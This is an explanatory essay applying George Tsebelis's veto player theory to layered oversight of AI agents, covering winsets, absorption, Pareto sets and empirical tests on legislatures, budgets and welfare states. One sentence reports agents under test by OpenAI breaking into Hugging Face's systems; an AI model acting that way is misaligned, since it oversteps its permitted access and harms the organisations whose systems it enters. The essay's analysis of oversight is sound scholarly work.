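# Veto players and new limits on AI agents under layered oversight

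## What is a veto player, and who holds a veto over what AI agents may do?

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before an existing rule can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the term in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare governments that otherwise have little in common. His main claim is that rules become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their wishes move further apart.

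AI agents, which are AI systems that act as well as answer questions, work under many authorities at once. The company that trained the model, the business that deploys the agent, the websites where it operates, and at least one government all have some power over what it does. If people come to think that something agents are already free to do is dangerous, having many overseers might make a new limit very slow to add. It might also mean that someone can always stop the activity. The outcome depends on what each overseer can block.

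### Veto players and the status quo

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains veto players by comparing Greece and the United States. Greece changes a law by a vote of its Parliament. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the President. Greece's Parliament is a collective veto player because its many members decide together, while the US President is an individual veto player.

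The status quo is the rule in force before anyone proposes a change, whatever its age or merit. A law passed last week counts, and so does the absence of a law. If no law mentions agents that book flights, the status quo is that agents may book flights.

The number of veto players depends on the voting rule as much as on the number of members. For years the governments in the European Union's Council of Ministers decided by unanimity, which made each of them a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified-majority voting, under which a large majority is enough, and Tsebelis now counts the Council as a single collective veto player. Political parties can also be veto players. If a three-party coalition government would fall when any one party left, each party has a veto, regardless of the constitution.

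Policy stability is the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that many veto players produce stability, but a single veto player only makes change possible, because a government that is free to rewrite a law may choose to leave it alone. Stability can also preserve policies of any political leaning. On his account, many veto players keep budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. The theory predicts how far policy can move, but predicting the direction requires knowing what the players want.

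### The layers over an agent

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can independently pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop, where it plans a step, acts with the tools available, observes the result and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back.

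So many bodies can block an agent because of this split between model and software. As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and nothing happens until a program with access to the email account carries it out. Anyone who can revoke the password, close the account or cut the connection can therefore halt the agent, whatever text the model produces.

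A layer, in what follows, is a body with its own power over what AI agents may do. Eight kinds matter most.

| Layer | What it can forbid or allow |
|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Can withhold a model, screen the requests that reach it, or withdraw it from customers |
| Model host, which runs the model on its computers | Can decline to run a model or end a customer's access |
| Protocol, the shared technical standard through which agents connect, and the people who maintain it | Can make proof of identity a condition of connecting, for those who adopt the standard |
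| Platform, such as an online marketplace | Can set terms for agents, refuse them entry and close their accounts |
| Deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work | Can choose its tools and permissions, insist on human approval, or switch it off |
| State, such as California | Can regulate companies and uses within its borders, where national law leaves room |
| National government | Can ban or license uses across the country, and can order a suspension where existing law gives it the power |
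| European Union | Can ban uses in every member country and set conditions for selling a system there |

These powers differ greatly in reach. Reid and colleagues observe that a company that runs every agent in a system can change any of them at will. Once its agents deal with those of other firms, it depends on contracts and platform terms, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. Public law has the least reach where agents act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes on how far they reach into eight technical parts of an AI system, with 0 for no reach. The average score is 1.9 for the four older parts, which include the training data and the model, and 1.0 for the four parts specific to agents. The regimes reach an agent's actions only through the deployer's general duties and a requirement for a stop button. Under the EU's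 AI Act, when an agent chains systems from several companies, no provider is responsible for the whole chain.

A layer is a veto player only over rules that cannot change without its consent. A marketplace that wants to ban agents from its site can rewrite its own terms at any time because it is the only veto player over them. If eight layers each keep their own rulebook, they are eight systems with separate decision-makers, and Tsebelis's argument gives no reason to expect deadlock among them. The argument applies when a rule is meant to bind several layers and cannot change without the consent of more than one. Much of the disagreement about layered oversight stems from different views of how many important limits on agents are rules of this kind.

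### A veto over a rule and a veto over an action

The word "veto" covers two powers. A veto over a rule is the power to block a change to a rule that binds several layers. A veto over an action is the power to block an agent, a model or a use, even if other layers would allow it.

Suppose the current rule lets agents pay bills without a person's approval, and a regulator proposes to require approval for any payment above $500. Three bodies have to consent. If any one of them refuses, the proposal fails and agents go on paying bills as before. Now suppose a bank starts declining all payments by agents, without seeking anyone's consent. Agents' payments through that bank stop the same day, even though the law still permits them.

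The first veto protects whichever rule is already in force, whether it allows or forbids unapproved payments. If the current rule forbids them and someone proposes to allow them, any one of the three bodies can preserve the ban by refusing. The bank's power can only restrict payments, since the bank can stop a payment the law allows but cannot make a forbidden payment lawful.

Much therefore depends on whether the starting point is permissive or prohibitive. A permissive default allows whatever no rule forbids, while a prohibitive default allows nothing until somebody has approved it. The United States has a permissive default for the development of new AI models. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise compulsory clearance in advance. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It bans certain practices outright and leaves everything off that list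 permitted, but it comes closer to a prohibitive default for systems it classes as high-risk, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Private bodies set defaults as well. A deployer in a permissive country can still require a manager to approve each tool before its agents may use it.

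One body may hold both kinds of veto. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was a veto over an action, and it needed no vote in Congress because it rested on existing export-control powers. The President, who heads the executive branch that gave the order, is also one of the three veto players over any federal statute on AI.

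Other bodies hold only one of these powers. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were and without needing a say in anyone's rules. American state legislatures write and amend AI statutes, but Perez reads those statutes as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, and as conferring no power to halt a running system. Perez also warns that control over agents is so divided that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running at another.

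Writers on AI governance who call for vetoes usually mean vetoes over actions. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want research institutions to have formal authority to halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when a credible risk of military misuse appears. They support the proposal with a small model of a chain of *n* actors, none of whom can stop the work alone. Each actor bears 1/*n* of the responsibility, and the chance that all of them coordinate is α raised to the power *n* − 1, where α is the chance of coordination for each further actor. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is the product of the two:

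ρ(*n*) = α<sup>*n*−1</sup> / *n*

With Sahoo and colleagues' default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this comes to about 0.13. A binding veto raises it to 1. They build that rise into the model as an assumption, so the figures illustrate their argument but are not evidence for it. The two literatures also use "veto" differently: Tsebelis argues that an added veto makes it harder to act on a problem by changing the rules, while Sahoo and colleagues treat a veto as what makes it possible to act at all.

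### Three meanings of "status quo bias"

A similar confusion surrounds the phrase "status quo bias", which has a psychological, an institutional and a critical meaning.

The psychological meaning comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave questionnaires to 486 economics students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, some students had inherited money and had to choose among several investments. Others had the same options, but their inheritance already included a large holding in one of them, and switching cost almost nothing. Across the questionnaire, students chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Extrapolating from the experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that if one of two evenly matched election candidates became the incumbent, that candidate would win by 59% to 41%. They meant this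 as a metaphor, not an explanation of real elections. A replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, tested four of the original scenarios on two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support in three.

Institutions can block change even when no one is biased toward the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, give an example in which three voters prefer a new arrangement and two prefer the old one, but change requires a two-thirds majority. The old arrangement stays, even though every voter has judged both options on their merits. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, call this effect of supermajority rules "institutional status quo bias" and treat it as a drawback that a designer of voting rules should minimize while still avoiding instability.

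The critical meaning is that someone favours the current arrangement more than it deserves. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference" for an option because it preserves the status quo. This definition is strict enough that they hesitate to apply it to a well-known experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and about 90% declined to swap, since the students may have grown fond of what they had. Critics of supermajority rules make a related complaint about institutions, that such rules unfairly privilege the status quo. Munger and Vanberg answer that these critics must then supply a standard for judging whether the status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate.

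Tsebelis's theory concerns only the institutional obstacle. His veto players know what they want and may have no attachment to the present rule for its own sake. In a real legislature, habit and procedure probably both slow change, and an observer can't tell from the slowness alone which is responsible.

The theory does not treat the obstacle as a fault, either. Tsebelis calls it a tautology that whether people want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo, and he is surprised how often others ignore this. He gives examples of both preferences: a capacity for quick change is good when a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under white rule, and a commitment to leave things alone is good once civil rights are in place. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the same conflict, seen in several fields of research, between the capacity to change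 policies when necessary and to sustain them when that is desirable.

There are two rival expectations for AI agents. The pessimistic one assumes a permissive default, under which agents may act unless a rule forbids it. A general limit needs the consent of several bodies, and any one of them can block it by withholding consent while agents spread and become more capable. The optimistic one assumes that layers of oversight can veto agents' actions. Each layer with a veto adds a chance to stop a dangerous expansion, and it can act without waiting for the others to agree.

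## How does the theory show that more veto players mean less change?

The pessimistic expectation rests on a result that Tsebelis derives from a spatial model. The model represents each possible rule as a point. The points lie on a line if the rules differ in one respect, such as strictness, and on a plane if they differ in two. Each veto player has an ideal point, the rule it would choose if it could decide alone. Of any two rules, it prefers the one nearer its ideal point, and it is indifferent if they are equally near.

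Suppose a national rule on AI agents can take any value from 0 to 10. At 0, agents may do whatever they are able to do, and at 10, a person must approve each action in advance. The current rule is at 2. Three bodies must consent to any change, and their ideal points are 3, 6 and 9, so all three want a stricter rule.

### What each player accepts

The player at 3 is one point away from the status quo, so it gains from any rule less than one point from 3. Those are the rules between 2 and 4, written (2,4), where round brackets exclude the end points. The player gains nothing from a rule at 4, which is as far from 3 as the status quo at 2.

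The same reasoning works for any player. A player with ideal point *x* accepts everything between the status quo *s* and 2*x* − *s*, the point equally far from *x* on the other side. For the player at 6, that point is 10, so the player accepts (2,10). For the player at 9, it is 16, which is past the end of the scale, so the player accepts every rule above 2 up to and including 10, or (2,10].

A new rule needs the consent of all three players, so it has to lie in all three ranges. The set of such rules is called the winset of the status quo, and here it is (2,4). A rule at 6 fails, although it is the ideal of one player and would bring the player at 9 four points closer to its own. When all the players want to move in the same direction, the one that wants to move least sets the limit. If the player at 6 were the only veto player, the rule would move straight to 6, and it would move again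 whenever that player's ideal changed.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis gives several reasons for using the size of the winset to measure policy stability. A larger winset contains more alternatives that can defeat the status quo, and one of them is more likely to also meet an outside requirement, such as a budget. A small winset allows only small changes, which the players may not bother to make if changing a rule itself takes effort.

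### Adding a veto player

With a fourth veto player, a new rule must lie in a fourth range as well. This requirement may remove rules from the winset or leave it as it was, but it cannot put any rule in. That is the whole proof that an added veto player never makes change easier, and it holds however many issues are at stake. How much harder change becomes depends on where the new player stands:

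| Ideal point of the added player | Rules it prefers to 2 | Rules that can now pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2,8) | (2,4), as before |
| 2.5 | (2,3) | (2,3) |
| 1 | (0,2) | None |

The player at 5 has a full veto but never has a reason to use it, because any change that suits both the player at 3 and the player at 9 also suits a player between them. Tsebelis calls this absorption. In his 1995 article, only players with identical wishes absorbed one another, but in 2000 he extended the idea to any player whose ideal point lies among those of the others.

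A newcomer whose position lies among those of the existing players never blocks a change they all want. Suppose the existing players all prefer some new rule to the status quo, and the newcomer does not. A boundary halfway between the two rules separates the positions closer to the new rule from those closer to the status quo. The existing players are all on the new rule's side and the newcomer is not, so the newcomer's position cannot lie among theirs.

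Absorption has to hold for every possible status quo. If the rule stood at 2, adding a player at 10 would leave the range of acceptable changes the same. But the original three do not absorb that player, because if the rule stood at 9.5, they would all agree to loosen it slightly and the player at 10 would refuse.

In France, the President must sign ordinances, which are measures the government issues itself, but cannot veto laws that Parliament passes. When the President belongs to the parliamentary majority, the signature is no extra obstacle. But President Mitterrand, a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign the majority's ordinances, so it had to bring the same measures to Parliament as bills.

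A simple count of veto players can therefore mislead, as Tsebelis warns. Adding ten agencies with ideal points between 3 and 9 would change nothing in the example, but adding a single one at 1 would rule out any tightening from 2. For a shared limit on AI agents, the number of bodies that must consent matters less than whether one of them is more reluctant than all the rest.

### Rules that cannot change at all

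If the rule in force is at 5, the player at 3 accepts only looser rules, and the players at 6 and 9 accept only stricter ones. No new rule is acceptable to all three, so the rule cannot change. The same is true of every rule from 3 to 9. These rules form the Pareto set, which Ganghof (2003) defines in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* as the policies that nobody could change without leaving at least one player worse off. On a line, the set runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest. On a plane with three players, it is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners.

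If the status quo is at 9, for example, the rule cannot be loosened. The player at 9 already has the rule it wants and would veto any change, even though the player at 3 would prefer almost any looser rule.

Greater distance between the players widens the Pareto set, the range of rules they cannot agree to change. Players at 5, 6 and 7 have the same average position as players at 3, 6 and 9, but the first group cannot change rules from 5 to 7, while the second cannot change any rule from 3 to 9. If the status quo is 2, the first group could agree on any rule up to 8, but the second could go no higher than 4. The effect of distance also depends on the status quo. Moving the strictest player from 9 to 10 puts the second group further apart but doesn't affect which rules can replace a status quo of 2.

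If the veto players span the whole political spectrum, Tsebelis expects change only where the status quo has become an anachronism that they all want to move away from in the same direction. A rule written before AI agents existed could be an anachronism of this kind. In the example, a status quo of 2 qualifies, but a status quo of 5 does not.

An accident or scandal may also shift the players' ideal points. Suppose agents cause serious harm and the three ideal points rise to 5, 8 and 10. From a status quo of 2, the winset widens from (2,4) to (2,8). But if only the two stricter players move, to 8 and 10, and the third stays at 3, the winset remains (2,4), because it widens only when the most reluctant player also comes to favour stricter limits.

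Tsebelis usually holds preferences fixed, and so expects systems with many veto players to cope badly with sudden shocks. Ganghof objects that governments and parties care about policies largely as means to an end. A shock can change their beliefs about which policies work, and may bring together players who were far apart. The model can allow for such shifts, but it can't predict how far an incident will change anyone's position.

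Deadlock also gives more freedom to the courts and officials who interpret a rule. Suppose an agency reads a rule at 5 so strictly that it works like a rule at 8. The three players cannot agree to reverse the agency, because 8 also lies in their Pareto set. Tsebelis therefore expects judges and bureaucrats to have more room to decide independently where there are many veto players, though he adds that they may not use it.

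### When a veto player is a group

A collective veto player that decides by simple majority on a single scale behaves like its median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Suppose the player at 3 is a board of five members with ideal points at 1, 2.5, 3, 5 and 8. A rule needs three votes to pass, and the three strictest members all accept any rule in (2,4), so the result is the same as before.

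If the board instead needs a qualified majority of four votes out of five, the member at 2.5 becomes decisive and the range shrinks to (2,3). If it needs all five, the member at 1 blocks every tightening. Here, raising the threshold to four or five votes has the same effect as adding an outside veto player at 2.5 or 1, respectively.

A high threshold blocks much more change in a divided group than in a cohesive one, whose members' wishes are close together. A more cohesive board, with members at 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, still has a median of 3. Under the four-fifths rule it can accept anything in (2,3.8), almost as much as under a simple majority.

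When a group decides more than one issue by simple majority, cohesion has the opposite effect. Different majorities can form behind different proposals, so a divided group can accept changes that a single person at its centre would reject. Tsebelis measures this with the yolk, a circle near the centre of the members' ideal points that is usually larger when they disagree more. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every change the group can accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. For an individual, *r* is zero, so the limit is *d*.

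Tsebelis applies this to the United States. If the President, the House and the Senate were three individuals, a status quo inside the triangle of their ideal points could not change. But the two chambers are groups, so small changes may still get through. He suggests this is why President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while smaller reforms later passed.

A bill can need more votes than the formal voting rule requires. The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate to prevent a vote (a filibuster). Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill. Tsebelis therefore classifies the Senate as a supermajority institution. A party that holds the presidency and both chambers may still need its opponents' votes to pass any important law.

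Absences can also raise the share of votes a proposal needs. The European Parliament must adopt some amendments by an absolute majority, which is more than half of all its members, present or not. If a quarter of the members are away, this takes two-thirds of those present, and if a third are away, three-quarters. A party that opposes every proposal has the same effect. Where four of six equal parties must agree and one always votes no, the proposer needs four of the other five.

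Stable coalitions turn one collective veto player into several. For example, five parties might have equal numbers of seats and ideal points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a status quo of 2. If any three can combine to pass a law, the parties at 5, 7 and 9 can agree on any rule between 2 and 8. If the parties at 3, 5 and 7 instead form a government that each can bring down, all three have vetoes, and the range shrinks to between 2 and 4, even though no party's seats or ideal point have changed.

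*The Core of the Constitution* (Hammond and Miller 1987) shows that two legislative chambers and an executive veto tend to make policy stable, and that the power to override the veto weakens this effect. Tsebelis calls the article the first coherent analysis of most of the phenomena he studies. Hammond and Miller examined the core, the set of outcomes that no proposal can defeat. Tsebelis uses the winset instead, because there may be no such outcome when several issues are under consideration.

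To see how an override works, suppose the player at 3 is a president and the player at 6 is the median member of a single-chamber legislature, and leave the third player aside. Without an override, the strictest rule the legislature can pass is just under 4. Now suppose two-thirds of the members can override a veto, and the member whose vote completes that majority is at 5. That member prefers any rule in (2,8) to the status quo, so the legislature can pass its own favourite, 6, even if the president vetoes it. The president is then no longer a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, despite keeping a formal veto.

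### Who makes the proposal

The winset shows which rules could pass. Which one does pass depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes an offer that the others can only accept or refuse. In the original example, the player at 3 would propose 3, its ideal, and the others would accept because 3 is better for them than 2. The players at 6 and 9 would each propose a rule just under 4, the strictest that the player at 3 would accept.

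Agenda power matters more when the winset is larger, and not at all when it is empty. With the winset at (2,4), the choice of proposer changes the result by almost one point. After the incident shifts the players to 5, 8 and 10, the most lenient player would propose 5 and either of the others would propose a rule just under 8, a difference of nearly three points.

This is why Tsebelis thinks the usual picture of presidential government is misleading. An American president can campaign for a bill, but Congress writes it and the president can only sign or refuse it. In parliamentary systems, the government usually controls the proposal. A body that can veto but not propose can protect a rule it likes, but it must wait for someone else to propose a better version of a rule it dislikes.

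A veto player can sometimes regain the advantage with a threat. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, analyses an executive who commits in advance to rejecting everything outside a stated range. If the player at 3 could bind itself to reject any rule but 3, the player at 9 would do best to propose 3, since the alternative is to stay at 2. But the others may not believe the threat, because it covers rules such as 3.5, which the player at 3 prefers to the status quo.

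These predictions assume that each player knows what the others want. If they do not, the player at 9 may propose 9 and lose, leaving the rule at 2 although all three would have preferred 3. Miller notes that real bargaining rarely ends with one offer. A player may veto a rule it likes in the hope of a better one next time, so the final rule often lies between what the proposer wanted and what the player threatening a veto demanded.

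### What the model assumes

Tsebelis assumes that a player will accept any improvement that outweighs the cost of making the change. Ganghof doubts this, especially for opposition parties, which may lose votes by helping a government to succeed. He describes the problem with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance a player will tolerate between its ideal and a new rule, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1.

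In the example, the player at 9 is seven points from the status quo. With a ratio of 0.6, which Ganghof uses as an illustration, it would accept only rules within 4.2 points of its ideal, so it would reject anything below 4.8. The player at 3 still rejects anything from 4 upwards, so no new rule can pass, although all three players want a stricter one. Advocates of strong AI limits who refuse half-measures could therefore block new limits, just as a reluctant government could. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example when a small coalition partner is willing to accept a slightly worse policy to stay in office. Change is then easier than Tsebelis's model predicts.

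When there is more than one issue, Tsebelis also assumes that players give each issue equal weight and do not make side payments, meaning that nobody compensates a player for accepting a rule it dislikes. Ganghof argues that without these assumptions almost nothing general would follow about the number of veto players, because players who care about different things could easily agree.

Suppose two bodies can each veto changes to two rules, one on human approval of agents' actions and one on keeping records of them. Both rules are now at 6 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. Body A wants approval at 8 and records at 4, while Body B wants approval at 4 and records at 8. The bodies can't agree to change either rule by itself, because one wants it stricter and the other wants it looser.

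Suppose someone proposes a package that raises both rules to 7. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between a package and a body's ideal is the sum of the squared gaps on the two issues. For Body A, this total rises from 2² + 2² = 8 to 1² + 3² = 10, so it refuses the package. Body B refuses for the same reason. But if Body A cares four times as much about approval as about records, its total falls from (4 × 4) + 4 = 20 to (4 × 1) + 9 = 13, and it accepts. If Body B cares four times as much about records as about approval, its total falls by the same amount, and it accepts too. Both rules then become stricter, although Body A would have vetoed the records increase alone and Body B would have vetoed the approval increase alone.

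Side payments work on a single issue too. Raising the original rule from 2 to 6 would move it from one point to three points away from the ideal of the player at 3, and four points closer to the ideal of each of the others. The player at 3 would agree if the others could offer it money, or a concession on another law, that it valued more than the two points it lost. Miller describes similar bargaining in American politics. Congress can combine provisions a president dislikes with ones the president badly wants in the same bill, and either side may hold up one bill to win concessions on another.

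Tsebelis accepts that such deals happen, but he excludes them because they would make systematic prediction impossible. If any favour can be exchanged for any other, somebody will accept almost any outcome in return for the right favour. His conclusion that veto players hold back change is therefore most secure where they have little to trade or cannot trust one another to keep their promises.

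## Have governments with more veto players changed their laws less?

Political scientists have tested the theory mostly on national governments, because parliaments keep records of their laws and researchers can estimate where each party stands. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He measured each government's ideological range, the distance on a left-right scale between the two veto players furthest apart. Governments with a wider range passed fewer significant laws. Governments passed more if they stayed in office longer or differed more from the government before them.

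The effect was small. As Ganghof points out, the most divided government passed on average only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is also no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these held office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) replaced Tsebelis's sample of 75 laws with about 5,600 reform measures. The researchers read more than 1,000 country reports, most by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and recorded each concrete change to social, labour, economic or tax policy in 13 countries over about 20 years from the mid-1980s. They counted a five-day wait for unemployment benefit as one measure, but not a vague statement that the government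 was fighting unemployment. The average country introduced 17.7 measures a year.

Across all governments, ideological range made no detectable difference. But in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, the predicted number of measures fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the range rose from its lowest value to its highest. Other governments fit the theory less well because the parties in the cabinet are not the same as the players whose consent is necessary. A minority government needs opposition votes, while an oversized coalition can lose a party and keep its majority. Tsebelis had counted every governing party as a veto player, partly because outvoting a partner is politically damaging, but his own results were also significant only for minimal winning cabinets. The theory seems to predict best when it counts only players whose consent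 is necessary, and much less well when it counts everyone who takes part in a decision.

Angelova and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent features such as a powerful president or second chamber. Their results therefore concern parties that share a cabinet and don't show how much an additional institution slows change. The layers that oversee AI agents resemble separate institutions more than they resemble parties in a cabinet.

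Smaller studies, several of which Angelova and colleagues review, have reached different results. Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws between the 1950s and the 1990s, but she counted minor laws along with important ones. Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect in Ireland from 1949 to 2000. Boockmann found no effect on the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 industrial democracies. Becher, in *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009), studied unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 rich countries between 1973 and 2000 and found that veto players limited ministers' ability to move policy towards their party's goals.

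### Taxes, deficits and inflation

The number of laws passed is a rough measure of change, because one law may change more than ten others combined. With taxes and budgets, researchers can measure the size of a change directly.

After the United States cut its income-tax rates in 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to follow. Hallerberg and Basinger compared how much these countries cut taxes on businesses and on the highest personal incomes up to 1990. Tsebelis reports that single-party governments made larger cuts, whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in Britain.

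Ganghof doubts that vetoes explain this. Left-wing parties that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich made them anyway, presumably because finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. If the new view spread from country to country, it probably also spread among the parties within each country, and the number of veto players would then hardly matter. Australia supports his doubt, because it made large cuts even though its Senate was an additional veto player that could block tax bills.

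German spending gives the theory better support. Bawn found that spending on programmes the Social Democrats favoured rose significantly after they joined the Christian Democrats in government in 1966. In 1969 the Social Democrats became the main party in a new coalition with the Free Democrats, but spending on those programmes stayed level. Tsebelis considers this consistent with his theory, because the Free Democrats wanted less spending and could block an increase.

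Deficits are especially informative because two theories make different predictions about them. According to the first, each party in a large coalition defends its own spending and leaves restraint to the others, so many veto players should mean high deficits. Tsebelis instead expects many veto players to preserve the existing pattern, whether deficits are high or low. The first theory cannot easily explain why Switzerland, which has many veto players, has low deficits. Franzese's study of advanced industrial countries supports Tsebelis, and also found that countries with single-party governments were able to change their existing pattern.

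Treisman found a similar pattern in inflation across 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal countries, where regional governments add veto players, tended to keep the inflation rates they had. Inflation was low in most of the advanced ones because federalism had helped preserve the cautious monetary policy of the early post-war years. Most of the developing ones had high inflation because federalism had preserved deficit spending and political control of money.

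If the same holds for AI, whether a government adopts a first rule on agents and what that rule says would matter more when the government has many veto players than when it can easily correct its mistakes.

### Building and cutting the welfare state

Welfare programmes let us compare adding a policy with removing one. Huber, Ragin and Stephens argued in 1993 that constitutions that disperse power slowed the growth of welfare states by giving opponents of expansion more places to intervene. Däubler reports considerable evidence for this, from case studies and statistics, in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* (2008).

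The statistical part depends on a debatable index, in which Huber and colleagues added up features such as federalism, a second chamber and referendums on a seven-point scale. Adding them up implies that a seventh veto point slows change as much as the first. They also gave double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for either choice, and notes that both raise the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best support the argument.

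Evidence on cuts is more mixed. In case studies published in 2005, Obinger, Leibfried and Castles found that federalism hampered cutbacks, although the effect varied with each country's conditions. But two large statistical studies that Däubler cites, by Korpi and Palme and by Allan and Scruggs, found no clear effect of veto players on cuts. Pierson had suggested a reason, which is that vetoes let a programme's defenders block a cut but also let politicians share the blame for it, so a government may make cuts jointly that it would not make alone. In Bonoli's work on European pensions, all the countries he studied passed reforms, but governments that faced more veto points made more concessions, which suggests that a veto may alter a reform without stopping it.

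New limits on AI agents are more like building a welfare state than cutting one, because in both cases no programme or rule exists at the start. The evidence of delay is stronger for building than for cutting. The parallel is loose, however, because a limit on agents may cost a government far less than a pension system.

### Change in spite of many vetoes

In a well-known study of the United States, Mayhew counted important laws and found no significant difference between periods of unified government and periods of divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. This runs against the idea that vetoes held by opposing parties prevent change, which implies that Congress should pass fewer important laws under divided government. Tsebelis replies that, because of the filibuster, important bills need votes from both parties in either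 case, so unified control removes a smaller obstacle than it seems to. He adds that presidents will seldom veto a bill with such support, and that Congress could probably override a veto. The reply is plausible, but it also means that comparing divided with unified government tells us little about his theory.

Hellman's work on economic reform in post-communist countries is harder to reconcile with the theory. He contends, in Ganghof's summary, that governments with more parties changed policy more substantially. An argument by Gehlbach and Malesky could explain such a result. Interest groups may lobby or bribe officials for an inefficient policy, but they have more people to win over if several veto players must consent and most of them prefer efficient policies. The vetoes then hinder opponents of reform as well as reformers.

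### Who counts, and what do they want?

The disagreements persist partly because researchers must make several contestable choices before testing anything. Ganghof identifies three: which actors are veto players, whether they are all equivalent, and what each prefers.

Courts show how hard it can be to identify the veto players. Tsebelis usually doesn't count judges separately because parties appoint people who share their views. In German tax policy, parties and constitutional judges agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties weighed that principle against revenue, efficiency and votes, while the judges had to decide what was legally defensible. They therefore wanted different laws, and the court became a crucial veto player.

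Parties with the same formal veto may use it very differently. A main opposition party that controls a second chamber can gain votes by making the government fail. In the Australian Senate, however, small parties and independents have held the decisive votes for most of the time since 1962. They cannot expect to lead a government and do not want to be known for obstruction, so they mostly revise bills rather than block them. An index that gives the same weight to every second chamber the government does not control does not capture this difference.

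Preferences are even harder to measure, because nobody can observe them directly. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' placement of parties on a general left-right scale, which may reveal little about what a party wants from a particular labour law. Ganghof suspects that if the 1999 test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scale and kept the theory. If so, the test's success is only weak evidence for the theory.

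Researchers have so much freedom in deciding who counts as a veto player that they can nearly always construct a veto explanation afterwards. Bonoli found that the British government, normally a textbook case of a single veto player, made significant concessions on pensions when it met strong opposition. He then treated the British executive as several separate players, which made the concessions fit the theory. But ministers may just have realised that their original plan would be too expensive or lose too many votes. Statistical work carries the same risk. Published indices include from two to ten kinds of veto player and rank countries differently, so at least one index will probably correlate with whatever outcome a researcher wants to explain.

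This problem also arises when the theory is applied to AI rules. After a proposed limit fails, an analyst can easily find a body that opposed it and call that body a veto player. To be convincing, the analyst would need evidence other than the failure itself to show what the body wanted and that its consent was necessary.

### Players who expect to meet again

In *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the economists Mariano Tommasi, Carlos Scartascini and Ernesto Stein object instead that Tsebelis analyses one decision at a time, while real veto players bargain year after year. They show with two models that an additional veto player can make policy easier to adapt when bargaining is repeated.

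In the first model, three parties have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Let each side be 6 units long. A party's loss is the squared distance between its ideal point and the policy. There are two periods, and before the second, a shock moves all three ideal points by the same amount in the same direction. The parties in power in the first period choose a policy and may lock it, for instance by writing it into the constitution, so that nobody can change it later.

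Suppose that only two parties hold vetoes in each period and that chance decides which two. They settle halfway between their ideal points, so each is 3 units away and loses 3² = 9. The excluded party is about 5.2 units away and loses 27. A party in power today has a two-thirds chance of being there in the next period, so if it leaves the policy open, its expected loss in that period is

(2/3 × 9) + (1/3 × 27) = 15.

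If it locks the policy, it loses 9 plus the average squared size of the shock. When that average is below 6, the two parties prefer to lock the policy, which leaves them unable to adjust it in response to the shock.

If all three parties have a veto, they choose the centre of the triangle, where each loses 12, and each knows that it will have a say next time. Locking the policy would give them no protection and would add the loss from the shock, so they leave it open and adjust it together. The additional veto player makes the policy more adaptable because no party fears exclusion any longer.

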